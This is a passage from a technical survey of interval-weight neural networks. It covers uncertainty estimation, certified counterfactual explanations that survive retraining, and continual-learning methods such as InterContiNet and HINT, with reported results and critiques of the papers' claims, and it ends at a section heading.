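Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, then tested whether the networks' uncertainty was higher on photographs of house numbers, which don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a random house-number photograph gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ordinary ensemble combines ten networks, and the other ensembles combine five each.

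| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, epistemic | AUROC, total | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.4% | – | – | 1 |
| CreINN | 84.2% | 0.727 | 0.745 | 4.6 |
| Two variational BNNs | 73.1–74.4% | 0.702–0.703 | 0.734–0.738 | 120–133 |
| Function-space BNN | 79.7% | 0.725 | 0.711 | 8.6 |
| Laplace bridge | 85.7% | 0.745 | 0.761 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 85.2% | 0.783 | 0.796 | – |
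| CreINN ensemble | 87.3% | 0.791 | 0.895 | – |
| Function-space BNN ensemble | 81.1% | 0.845 | 0.821 | – |
| Laplace bridge ensemble | 89.1% | 0.838 | 0.834 | – |

A CreINN ran far faster than the variational BNNs and separated the two kinds of image slightly better. However, the Laplace bridge was faster and more accurate than the CreINN and had a higher AUROC. It puts a distribution over an ordinary network's class probabilities instead of its weights. The CreINN ensemble had the best AUROC for total uncertainty but came third for epistemic uncertainty, the kind that should identify unfamiliar images.

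A second test used chest X-rays with two classes, pneumonia and normal. The team discarded the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all discard rates. Ranking images by epistemic uncertainty gave an average of 0.938 for the CreINN ensemble and 0.948 for the ordinary ensemble. Ranking them by total uncertainty gave 0.960 for the CreINN ensemble and 0.954 for the ordinary one. On this evidence, CreINNs are competitive, but it isn't clear that the epistemic part of their uncertainty is the useful part.

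With more than two classes, a network in the weight box can give probabilities outside the computed intervals. The paper claims otherwise, but its proof varies only one logit at a time and holds the others at their midpoints. In the example, the logits could be (1, 0, 1), which give the third class a probability of 0.42, outside its interval of [0.65, 0.85]. If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, some network in the box produces these logits, because each logit then depends on its own weights.

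Another problem with the deeper CreINNs is that their intervals may exclude outputs that networks in the box produce. To stop the intervals from growing too wide, these CreINNs rescale the midpoints and radii of each batch separately. This shrinks an interval with an average radius to a single point unless the network has learned to add some width back.

### Wrapping a Bayesian posterior

In *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification*, Sultana, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive interval weights from a trained Bayesian neural network. They cut off the tails of a weight's posterior and convert the rest into a *belief function*, which assigns probability to whole intervals instead of single values. They then fit a standard distribution to these intervals and sample the new weights from it. In the main experiments, they "wrapped" only 5% of the weights this way and gave the others intervals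 of one standard deviation either side of the mean.

On MNIST with eight hidden units, the BNN's accuracy was 72.4%, and the wrapped network reached about 91.0% after further training. But an INN trained from random starting weights reached 91.1%, so wrapping added nothing at this size. Wrapping helped more in smaller networks. With two hidden units, it raised accuracy from 57.8% to between 62.4% and 64.8%, depending on which weights were wrapped. Choosing the weights at random worked best, ahead of choosing those with the most uncertain posteriors.

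Wrapping also improved the detection of unfamiliar images, raising the AUROC from 0.533 for the ordinary INN to 0.667. However, Sultana and colleagues average the upper and lower bounds into a single value and estimate uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. The result therefore supports wrapping as a way to set starting weights, but it doesn't show that interval width measures uncertainty.

### Surrogates for simulations and materials

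Engineers often know an input only as a range, such as the stiffness of a manufactured part, and need the resulting range of stresses. The standard approach searches for the minimum and maximum separately at every point of a simulated structure. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, replace this search with a neural network that maps input intervals directly to output intervals. They compare INNs with IBP, CROWN and ordinary networks that treat the two ends of each interval as separate numbers. They report that these approaches take much less computation than the search and can be accurate. This is close to the original use of interval weights, because the uncertainty is already in the data and the network only has to propagate it.

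Singh, Padmanabha and colleagues (2026), in *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification*, model how the stress in a rubber-like material depends on its deformation. They train separate networks for the lower, average and upper response, starting the lower and upper networks from the average network's weights. The bounds come only from the lower and upper networks, not from a box of weights between them. They contained nearly all the noisy stresses in both the training and test data, even though the test deformations reached 40% and the training data varied each component by at most 20%.

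The loss that Singh and colleagues use only penalises observations that fall outside the bounds. It can't guarantee that the bounds enclose the observations, although they describe the bounds as doing so "by construction". The simulated noise was also normally distributed, so any finite bound will eventually miss an observation.

### Enclosure and coverage

Interval arithmetic guarantees *enclosure*, meaning that the output interval contains the output of every network in the box, whatever the data. *Coverage*, the proportion of real targets that fall inside the interval, was only a third for the neuron with three targets.

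Computing the range of outputs more accurately can even worsen coverage. Oala's method fits the weights so that the interval computed by IBP suits the targets, but the dependency problem may make that interval wider than the true range of outputs. Replacing IBP with an exact method after training would describe the networks in the box more accurately, but it would also narrow the intervals, which could lower their coverage but not raise it.

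Good coverage on the training data also doesn't show that the intervals will widen where the model lacks data. The neuron's interval has a width of 0.25 times the size of x. At x = 0 the width is zero, even if every training example was at x = 2. At x = 4 the interval is [4.3, 5.3], which contains none of the targets if the true relationship levels off at 3. A Bayesian posterior over this single weight would have the same fault. Larger networks are more flexible, but the width still depends partly on the size of the activations. Wang and colleagues found that uncertainty rose when they made the test images brighter. This could be because the brighter images were less familiar, or because larger pixel values produce wider intervals.

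*Conformal prediction*, which Shafer and Vovk set out in a 2008 tutorial, does guarantee coverage of new targets. It can be added to any INN:

1. Set aside some examples that played no part in training, for instance 99 of them.
2. For each one, measure how far the target lies outside the output interval, using a negative number if it lies inside.
3. Sort these distances and take the 90th smallest.
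4. Widen every future interval by that distance at both ends.

If the new example and the 99 others are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The widened interval therefore contains the new target with probability at least 90%. For the neuron, about two-thirds of the targets lie 0.15 outside the interval, so the 90th distance will almost certainly be 0.15 and the interval becomes [2, 2.8]. Oala's bound needed [1.15, 3.65] for the same guarantee. Like that bound, the conformal guarantee holds on average over inputs, but not for each input separately.

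Conformal prediction assumes that data are exchangeable, and Oala and colleagues object that real data rarely are. But their own bound requires new data to follow the training distribution. It also uses the examples that the network was fitted to, so overfitting can make it fail. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by calibrating on separate examples. The objection still matters for the CT scans, because images of the same patient resemble each other. Calibrating on hundreds of images from one patient wouldn't guarantee 90% coverage for the next patient.

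## Will a prediction or explanation survive retraining?

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income were $4,000 higher. The applicant finds a job that pays that much more and reapplies a year later. By then the bank has retrained the model on newer data, and the new model might still reject the application.

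An altered input that gets the desired prediction is a *counterfactual explanation*. Most methods look for the one closest to the original input, because it requires the smallest change from the applicant. But the closest one lies right at the boundary between refusal and approval, so it can stop working if the boundary moves even slightly. In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) found the closest counterfactuals for some small neural networks and then retrained the networks. Depending on the dataset, only 22% to 63% of the counterfactuals still worked.

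A weight box can certify a counterfactual before the retraining happens, provided that the bank can say how far the weights might move.

### Plausible model shifts

If θ stands for the current weights and θ′ for the weights after retraining, a *plausible model shift* is any change that satisfies

‖θ′ − θ‖ₚ ≤ δ

The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance when p = 2 and the largest change in any single weight when p = ∞. Jiang and colleagues use p = ∞ in their experiments, so the plausible models fill a weight box in which every weight can move by up to δ. For p = 2, the same box contains every plausible model but also many others. With 10,000 weights, the corners of the box are 100δ from its center, while the limit is δ.

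Replacing each weight with its interval gives the *interval abstraction* of the classifier, which produces an interval of approval probabilities for any application. If the whole interval is at least 0.5, every model in the box predicts approval, and if it is below 0.5, every model predicts refusal. Otherwise the result is undefined. A counterfactual is *robust* if every model in the box predicts approval for it. It is *strictly robust* if every model also predicts refusal for the original application, which certifies the original prediction. If this second condition fails, some plausible model might predict approval for the original application, and the applicant might not need to change anything.

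Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression model with weights (−1, 1). Its score is −x₁ + x₂, and it approves an applicant if the score is at least 0, which means a probability of at least 0.5. We can think of x₁ as the applicant's debts and x₂ as income, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If each weight can move by 0.1, the first weight lies in [−1.1, −0.9] and the second in [0.9, 1.1].

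| Application | Current score | Lowest score | Highest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.7, 0.5) | −0.2 | −0.77 + 0.45 = −0.32 | −0.63 + 0.55 = −0.08 | every model refuses |
| Higher income, (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | −0.77 + 0.63 = −0.14 | −0.63 + 0.77 = 0.14 | undefined |
| Still higher income, (0.7, 0.86) | 0.16 | −0.77 + 0.774 = 0.004 | −0.63 + 0.946 = 0.316 | every model approves |

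An income of 0.7 is enough for the current model but not for all the retrained ones. An income of 0.86 is enough for all of them, and they all reject the original application, so this counterfactual is strictly robust.

The lowest score is the current score minus 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂), so applications with large feature values need a bigger safety margin. This can change which advice is best. For the current model, raising income by 0.2 works as well as cutting debts by 0.2, but a guarantee requires raising income by about 0.36 or cutting debts by about 0.29.

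### Checking a neural network

The sums in the table are exact because the model has only one layer. In a deeper network, IBP's bounds can be too loose, so Jiang and colleagues use a mixed-integer program (MIP) based on Prabhakar and Afzal's 2019 encoding.

A MIP can't usually multiply uncertain weights by uncertain activations exactly, but it can here, because an activation z that comes out of a ReLU is never negative. If the weight lies in [W − δ, W + δ], the product must lie between (W − δ)z and (W + δ)z, and both of these limits are linear in z. A unit with value v, bias b and incoming activations zⱼ then has to satisfy

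v ≥ sum over j of (Wⱼ − δ)zⱼ + (b − δ)

v ≤ sum over j of (Wⱼ + δ)zⱼ + (b + δ), if the unit is on

v = 0, if the unit is off

A whole-number variable for each unit indicates whether it is on or off. The solver minimizes the final score, and the counterfactual is robust if the minimum is at least 0. The result is exact because each weight occurs only once and can take any value in its interval. For the earlier network that subtracts two copies of a unit, this MIP would give the exact range [−0.44, 0.44], whereas IBP gave about [−0.60, 0.60].

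When there are several classes, Jiang and colleagues compute the lowest logit for the desired class and the highest logit for each of the others. The counterfactual passes if the desired class's lowest logit is at least as high as every other class's highest. Because this test bounds each logit separately, it can reject a counterfactual that every network in the box assigns to the desired class. Minimising the difference between two logits in a single MIP would avoid this.

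### Searching for robust counterfactuals

Jiang and colleagues' first algorithm uses the check to search for a robust counterfactual. It runs any existing method for finding counterfactuals, checks the result, and allows a greater distance from the original input each time the check fails. It may run out of attempts before it succeeds.

Their second algorithm searches the training data for the nearest example that gets the desired prediction from every model in the box. It can then move this example towards the original input in small steps, as long as the check still passes. It always succeeds if the training data contain at least one robust example.

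The team tested both algorithms on four datasets about income, reoffending and credit. They trained each network on half of the data and kept the other half for retraining. Of the 15 retrained networks, some were trained from scratch on all the data, some were trained without 1% of the original data, and some were updated with a little new data. The table compares the closest counterfactuals with those the first algorithm found for two values of δ. All the counterfactuals it found for the larger δ remained valid.

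| Dataset | Closest: still valid | Closest: distance | δ = 0.02: still valid | δ = 0.02: distance | Larger δ | Larger δ: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48.5% | 0.009 | 100% | 0.021 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| COMPAS reoffending | 25.6% | 0.019 | 99.8% | 0.035 | 0.079 | 0.096 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 63.3% | 0.016 | 100% | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.032 |
| HELOC home loans | 22.0% | 0.014 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.049 |

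At δ = 0.02, the applicant has to change 1.4 to 2.3 times as much as the closest counterfactual requires. ROAR, a 2021 method that searches for robust counterfactuals without certifying them, was about as reliable, but its counterfactuals were at least nine times as far away as these.

Many of the certified counterfactuals also describe applicants unlike anyone in the data, so the advice may be unrealistic. The second algorithm usually avoids this because it starts from real examples, but its counterfactuals were mostly farther from the original applicant.

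The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units. Even so, the first algorithm took up to 19 seconds to find 20 counterfactuals at δ = 0.02 and up to 37 seconds at the larger δ. The second took up to 11 minutes. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that checking robustness to model changes is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large network.

### Training a model to give robust explanations

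The bank could also train its model so that robust counterfactuals are easier to find. Meyer, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift*, train a classifier together with a second network that generates counterfactuals:

classifier's loss = prediction error + worst-case error on the counterfactual

generator's loss = distance from the original + error on the counterfactual + worst-case error on the counterfactual

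Each term has its own weighting. The worst case is taken over all the models in a weight box that still give the original input the same prediction. Training can't compute this worst case exactly, so it minimises an upper bound on it from IBP or CROWN.

Ordinary IBP and CROWN can't use the condition that the original input keeps its prediction. Suppose a linear model has weights w₁ in [−1, 3] and w₂ in [−3, 1] and a bias b in [−4, 0]. The original input (4, 1) gets a positive score, and the counterfactual (−4, −1) should get a negative one. IBP bounds the counterfactual's score above by 4 + 3 + 0 = 7. But the model that gives this score also gives the original input a score of −7, so the person no longer needs a counterfactual. If we require 4w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 0, the counterfactual's score can't exceed 2b, which is at most 0.

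Meyer and colleagues' *Simul-CROWN* adds this requirement to the CROWN bounds, but in their tests, training with plain IBP worked about as well. One likely reason is that a counterfactual is usually close to the original input. A model that wrongly refuses the counterfactual will then usually refuse the original too, so the requirement excludes few such models.

After training, they could certify 70% of the counterfactuals for home loans, 81% for credit card defaults and 97% for students passing online courses. The paper's conclusion describes these rates as "typically over 90%", but only one of the three is above 90%. CounterNet, an earlier method that trains the same two networks without the worst-case terms, reached 26%, 0% and 0%.

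The difference was much smaller when the team actually retrained the models. With new random seeds, 88% to 94% of the certified method's counterfactuals remained valid, compared with 82% to 92% of CounterNet's. After further training on changed data, the certified method kept 98.7% valid for fetal heart recordings and 99.5% for life expectancy, compared with 98.1% and 96.7% for CounterNet. Most of the practical benefit therefore seems to come from training the two networks together, while the worst-case terms mainly make the results provable.

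Each round of training took 15 to 23 times as long as usual. Generating a counterfactual afterwards took under a millisecond, while methods that search for each one separately took about three to six seconds. But the search methods found counterfactuals up to seven times closer to the original.

### Explanations that rank the features

A bank might instead tell applicants which features influenced the decision most. Many of these *feature attributions* are computed from the input gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each feature changes. Someone can alter a model's weights so that its predictions stay almost the same but its attributions change, for example to hide the influence of a protected characteristic.

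Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, bound these changes by carrying a weight box through the network and back again with interval back-propagation. This gives an interval for each feature's gradient, which the method can use to rule out two kinds of attack:

- In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants a particular explanation. The method finds the point in the gradient box closest to that target. If even this point is too far away, the attack can't succeed.
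- In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker wants any large change. The method finds the point in the box farthest from the original explanation. If even this point is close enough, the attack can't succeed.

In the earlier two-layer example, the input gradient is (−0.5, −1.5). When the weights can move by 0.1, its components stay within [−1.79, 0.73] and [−2.99, −0.47]. An attacker who wants to hide the second feature might aim for (−1.5, 0). The closest point in the box is (−1.5, −0.47), and its mean squared error from that target is about 0.11. The certificate therefore rules out this attack if success requires an error of 0.1 or less.

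The box is much less informative about untargeted attacks, where it is too loose to show that the explanation is stable. Its farthest point has an error of about 1.95, but replacing the whole explanation with zeros would give an error of only 1.25.

Wicker and colleagues also add the width of the gradient intervals to the training loss. They report that, of the training methods they tested, only theirs produced certifiable explanations on all six datasets, which ranged from financial records to medical images. Their threat model involves deliberate tampering, but the same certificate covers ordinary retraining that keeps the weights inside the box.

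### When retraining leaves the box

All of these certificates depend on the new weights being close to the old ones. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) object that a model's weights can change a lot while its predictions barely change.

In the two-layer example, the hidden units have output weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function exactly the same but moves each output weight by 2, which is 12 times the certified radius of 1/6. A layer of 20 units has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ equivalent orderings, and training from a new random seed could produce a network close to any of them.

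The bank can solve this problem by reordering the new network's units to match the old ones as closely as possible. Reordering doesn't change any predictions, so the certificate applies if the reordered weights fall inside the box. But two training runs can also differ in more than the order of their units, and reordering won't remove those other differences.

Jiang and colleagues accept that weights can move arbitrarily far when a model is retrained from scratch. For such cases, they raise δ until every counterfactual in a validation set remains valid on ten retrained models. This gave δ = 0.02 for the neural networks on all four datasets. Yet when they only updated the networks with 10% of the new data, some weights moved by 0.04 to 0.091 on average. Many of the retrained networks must therefore have been outside the box, so the certificate doesn't explain why nearly all the counterfactuals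 in the table remained valid at δ = 0.02. Here, δ controls how cautious the advice is, and the evidence that the advice lasts comes from the retraining experiments.

The bank can make a stronger claim if it promises only that the advice will survive incremental updates, which start from the current weights. It can measure how far the weights move in trial updates and choose δ accordingly. Jiang and colleagues use the average over five updates, which is too low for a guarantee because some of those updates probably moved the weights farther, so the maximum is safer. If the next update is exchangeable with n trial updates, the probability that it moves the weights farther than all of them did is at most 1/(n + 1), so 19 trials are enough for 95% confidence. This fails if future data change more than the trial data did. A box computed from the possible training datasets wouldn't need trial updates.

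The δ needed also depends on the kind of update. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the team estimated δ = 0.01 from incremental updates. When they included full retraining in the test, at most 86% of the counterfactuals certified for that δ remained valid. Reaching 100% required δ = 0.08.

### Guarantees without a weight box

Hamman and colleagues drop the limit on the weights and make assumptions about the model's outputs instead. They assume that retrained models agree with the current one on average at every input, and that they vary little on inputs like those in the data. They also assume that no model's output changes faster than a fixed rate γ as the input changes. If m(x) is the current model's approval probability, the *stability* of a counterfactual x is

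R(x) = average over k random points xᵢ near x of [m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖]

This is high if the model confidently approves everything in the neighbourhood. If M is the retrained model, then

probability that M(x) ≥ R(x) − ε is at least 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γₘ + γ)²σ²))

where γₘ is the maximum rate for the current model and σ is the spread of the random points. If R(x) − ε is at least 0.5, the retrained model will probably approve the counterfactual.

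Taking more random points brings this probability as close to 1 as we like. This is possible because the theorem also assumes that each retrained model's average output around x differs from the current model's by less than some amount ε′, where ε′ is less than half of ε. All the uncertainty about retraining is in ε′, which the theorem gives no way to estimate.

The condition is also very hard to meet at the paper's experimental settings. With 21 features and σ = 0.1, the random points are about 0.45 away from x on average. If γ is greater than about 1.1, R(x) is below 0.5 even when the current model gives every one of these points a probability of 1, so no counterfactual can qualify.

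The experiments instead use a relaxed measure, which replaces γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with the actual difference between m(x) and m(xᵢ). Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that this measure has no guarantee. Across 50 networks retrained from new random seeds, it raised the proportion of valid counterfactuals from 39% to 98% for home loans and from 59% to 98% for German credit data. These counterfactuals were about 2.5 and 3.4 times as far from the original input as the closest ones.

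Jiang and colleagues included a method based on this measure in their own tests. On every dataset, at least 98.7% of its counterfactuals survived retraining, but 20% to 92% of them could have received a certificate at δ = 0.02, and at most 6% at the larger values of δ. A counterfactual that fails the box test may therefore still be very likely to survive ordinary retraining.

Hamman and colleagues prove that for any counterfactual, someone can deliberately design a model that behaves almost identically to the current one but rejects that counterfactual. Their probabilistic guarantee doesn't cover such a model. A weight box rules it out as long as the weights stay inside the box, because every model in the box approves a certified counterfactual.

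## Can weight intervals prevent forgetting?

A bank that worries about retraining can restrict the training so that the weights never leave a box it has already checked. Then it doesn't have to predict how far they will move. Researchers first tried this in continual learning, where the network must usually learn each new task without the data from earlier ones, because the old data may be too private to store or retraining on everything may cost too much.

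The main difficulty in continual learning is *catastrophic forgetting*. Gradient descent on a new task changes weights that the old tasks depend on, so accuracy on the old tasks can collapse. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, by Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive in snow and must still know how after a summer of further training.

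### Three test settings

Most tests cut an existing dataset into pieces. Split MNIST has five tasks: telling 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 from 9. The network trains on them in order and then takes a test on all five, in one of three settings:

- *Task-incremental*: each test image comes with the number of its task, and the network has a separate output layer for each task.
- *Domain-incremental*: the task number is missing, and a single output layer has two classes. The network must say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd.
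- *Class-incremental*: the task number is missing, and the network must choose among all ten digits.

Guessing scores 50% in the first two settings and 10% in the third. A network that remembers only the last pair scores about 20% in the class-incremental setting.

### Finding weights that suit every task

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) represents each task by the set of weights that meet some requirement on it, such as a maximum error. To forget nothing, the learner must always choose weights in the intersection of the sets for all the tasks so far.

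The intersection of the tasks' weight intervals may be empty. Suppose a network has one weight, and three tasks need it to lie in [0.2, 0.8], [0.5, 1.4] and [0.9, 1.2]. The first two intervals overlap from 0.5 to 0.8, but the third starts at 0.9, so no value suits all three tasks. The network must then fail at least one of them, however it is trained.

Even when the sets overlap, a common point may be hard to find. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the problem is NP-hard if the safe sets can be arbitrary polytopes. Their example, a linear model that must predict every target to within ε, is unconvincing because each target gives two linear inequalities, and a linear program can find a common solution in polynomial time. But the safe sets of a neural network have much more complicated shapes, and fitting even one task can be NP-hard.

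Boxes are easy to intersect. For each weight, the intersection runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. If the first number is greater than the second for any weight, the boxes have no common point. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore look for a box inside each safe set. This replaces the NP-hard problem with an easier one, although they describe it as reducing the problem to polynomial time. The boxes may not overlap even when the full safe sets do, and gradient descent may still fail to find good weights inside the box.

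### Training inside a shrinking box

The method, *InterContiNet*, trains the centres and radii of its weight intervals in two phases for each task:

1. Train the centres with the ordinary loss, leaving the radii alone.
2. Fix the centres and set the radii as wide as allowed. Then shrink them by gradient descent on the worst-case loss until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the ordinary training accuracy.

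IBP computes an interval for each logit. The worst-case loss uses the lower end of the interval for the correct class and the upper end for every other class.

From the second task on, each new interval must lie inside the old one. InterContiNet ensures this by training two unrestricted numbers, μ and ν, for each weight:

new centre = old centre + tanh(μ) × old radius

new radius = σ(ν) × distance from the new centre to the nearer end of the old interval

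Since tanh lies between −1 and 1 and the sigmoid function σ lies between 0 and 1, the new interval stays within the old one for all values of μ and ν.

In the one-weight example, the first interval is [0.2, 0.8]. If training on the second task moves the centre to 0.7, the nearer end is 0.1 away, so the new interval can be at most [0.6, 0.8]. Weights between 0.5 and 0.6 are also safe for the second task, but the new interval excludes them because it has to be symmetrical about its centre. If a third task needed a weight in [0.4, 0.55], the values from 0.5 to 0.55 would suit all three tasks, but InterContiNet could no longer reach them.

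### What InterContiNet guarantees

Suppose every network in the first box classifies at least 90% of the first task's training images correctly. The second box lies inside the first and the third inside the second, so every network in the later boxes also gets at least 90% on those images. Nobody needs to see the images again. (The theorem in the paper prints one of its inequalities the wrong way round, but the argument in the text is correct.)

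In one run on Fashion-MNIST, InterContiNet reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. With the threshold set to 95%, accuracy on that task cannot fall below about 90.5% (0.95 × 95.3%), however many tasks follow.

This guarantee covers only the training images used to compute the bound. Accuracy on new images could fall further, and bounding it would require held-out data and a correction for sample size. InterContiNet also estimates the certified accuracy from the last few batches, so an exact certificate would need one more pass over the whole task before the owner deletes the data. The training loop stops after a set number of rounds, so it can end before reaching the threshold.

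The network also can't use *batch normalisation*, which rescales activations using running averages. Those averages change as new tasks arrive, so a bound computed earlier might no longer hold.

### Accuracy and room to learn

The 2022 experiments compared InterContiNet with methods that discourage forgetting but give no guarantees. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that seem most important for earlier tasks. *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF) trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs on the new data. The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training. Its last column is the fraction of each task's accuracy that InterContiNet was set to certify.

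| Dataset and setting | Plain SGD | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | All data at once | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 90% |
| MNIST, domain | 64.6% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 99.0% | 80% |
| MNIST, class | 19.0% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% | 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST, task | 92.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, domain | 82.8% | 92.1% | 88.6% | 92.7% | 96.4% | 80% |
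| Fashion-MNIST, class | 19.9% | 19.9% | 39.5% | 35.1% | 82.5% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, task | 64.7% | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 93.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 69.2% | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 90.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, class | 15.6% | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 82.7% | 10% |

InterContiNet did best in the task-incremental setting on the two simpler datasets. Its low scores in the class-incremental setting probably come from failing to learn the tasks rather than forgetting them. On Fashion-MNIST, if it kept at least 90% of the accuracy it reached on each task, its final average of 35.1% means it initially averaged at most 39%. The weight intervals protected the early tasks but left too little room to learn the later ones.

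On CIFAR-10, the guarantee is practically vacuous. In the domain-incremental setting, a network that always gives the same answer scores 50%, while a 10% threshold certifies less than 10%. The CIFAR-10 scores are therefore ordinary test results that the certificate doesn't explain. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues blame the looseness of IBP, which they say makes training numerically unstable even in moderately sized networks. They cite InterContiNet's learning rates, which range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000.

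A higher threshold makes the boxes shrink faster. Wołczyk and colleagues measured this on Fashion-MNIST using the sum of the radii rather than the volume, which falls to zero as soon as a single weight has no room to move. Higher thresholds preserved more accuracy on the first task but made later tasks harder to learn. Even with a threshold of 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout the five tasks, so confining the weights to a box reduced forgetting far more than the certificate guaranteed.

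In a longer test with 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, InterContiNet could still learn new tasks at the end. This test also used a threshold of 5%, so it doesn't show how long the network could keep learning under a useful guarantee. A box can never grow, so a long enough sequence of demanding tasks could leave no room to learn more.

### Intervals on task embeddings

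Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) argue in *HINT* that InterContiNet is hard to train because it has to control an interval for every weight. They use a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network, the target network. Each task has an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that the hypernetwork turns into the target network's weights for that task. For Split MNIST, 24 to 72 numbers determine almost half a million weights.

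HINT puts the intervals on the embedding. IBP propagates this small box through the hypernetwork to get a weight box, then propagates the weight box through the target network to bound the logits. Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss at the centre and the worst-case loss.

The hypernetwork itself changes with every new task, so an old embedding could start to produce different weights. To discourage this, HINT adds a penalty:

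penalty = β × average of ‖old weights − new weights‖²

Here the old weights come from the hypernetwork as it was before the new task. The average covers every earlier task. When the intervals matter at test time, it also covers three points in each embedding box: the corner where every number is lowest, the centre, and the corner where every number is highest.

If the task number is available at test time, HINT uses that task's embedding. Otherwise, it can look for a *universal embedding* that lies in every task's box and gives one set of weights for all tasks. HINT ensures that the boxes always overlap. In an embedding of M numbers, each interval has radius γ/M and centre (γ/M) × cos(a), where γ is fixed and a is learned. The centre's distance from zero never exceeds the radius, so every interval contains zero, and all the boxes share at least the all-zero embedding.

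The shared embedding can't produce weights that suit all three tasks if no such weights exist, as in the one-weight example. It can help only if, at the end of training, every embedding in each task's box still gives good weights for that task.

### When HINT's guarantee holds

HINT's theorem assumes that the final hypernetwork still produces good weights throughout each old task's box. Under that assumption, the embeddings common to all the boxes suit every task. Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only while the penalty remains effective.

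A small penalty doesn't prove that the weights have barely changed across the whole interval. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, e₁ and e₂, each in [−0.1, 0.1], and the old hypernetwork always sets a certain weight to 1. If the new one sets it to 1 + e₁ − e₂, the penalty is zero, because e₁ = e₂ at the two corners and the centre that HINT checks. But at (0.1, −0.1) the weight is now 1.2.

The owner could check the old tasks without their data. After each task, the owner could store the weight box for which the worst-case accuracy was certified. After the last task, the owner could use IBP to test whether the final hypernetwork still maps each task's embedding box into its stored weight box. If it does, that task's certificate still applies.

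The penalty did not prevent HINT from forgetting in a test with 100 versions of MNIST, each with its pixels in a different order. Training on later tasks clearly lowered HINT's accuracy on earlier ones, though it remained better than guessing on every task.

A further gap is that HINT's bounds for convolutional networks are not sound. HINT runs the target network only twice, once with every weight at its lower end and once with every weight at its upper end, and treats the two outputs as the bounds. If a neuron outputs w₁ − w₂ and both weights lie in [0.9, 1.1], both runs give 0, but the true range is [−0.2, 0.2]. Krukowski and colleagues call this method a relaxation and prove that its interval lies inside the fully computed one, but a sound bound must contain every possible output. Their results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are therefore not certified.

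### HINT's results

HINT was more accurate than InterContiNet in every comparison:

| Setting | Dataset | InterContiNet | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Split MNIST | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Task | Split CIFAR-10 | 72.6% | 90.9% |
| Task | Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 42.0% | 79.2% |
| Domain, universal embedding | Split MNIST | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| Domain, universal embedding | Split CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 74.0% |
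| Class | Split MNIST | 40.7% | 55.4% |
| Class | Split CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 24.2% |

(Another table in the paper gives 78.8% and 72.9% for the last two rows. Those figures are close to the domain-incremental results, so they may have the wrong label.)

The biggest gains came in the task-incremental setting, where HINT can produce different weights for each task. Intervals probably contributed little to these gains, since HNET, an earlier hypernetwork method without intervals, also scored 99.8% on Split MNIST. HINT's relaxation also let it use batch normalisation on CIFAR, which InterContiNet couldn't do.

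Against other methods of the time, HINT had the best task-incremental result on a ten-task version of CIFAR-100, with 77.5% to the runner-up's 76.4%. On TinyImageNet it scored 66.1%, while the best method scored 70.9%. It did much worse in the class-incremental setting, where it had to work out the task from the entropy of the predictions. There it scored 55.4% on Split MNIST, compared with 91.8% for a method that generates artificial examples of the old tasks and trains on them.

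The universal embedding comes closest to the original aim of using one set of weights for every task, but it failed on the hardest test. On five CIFAR-100 tasks of 20 classes each, its accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for guessing.

### Intervals on activations

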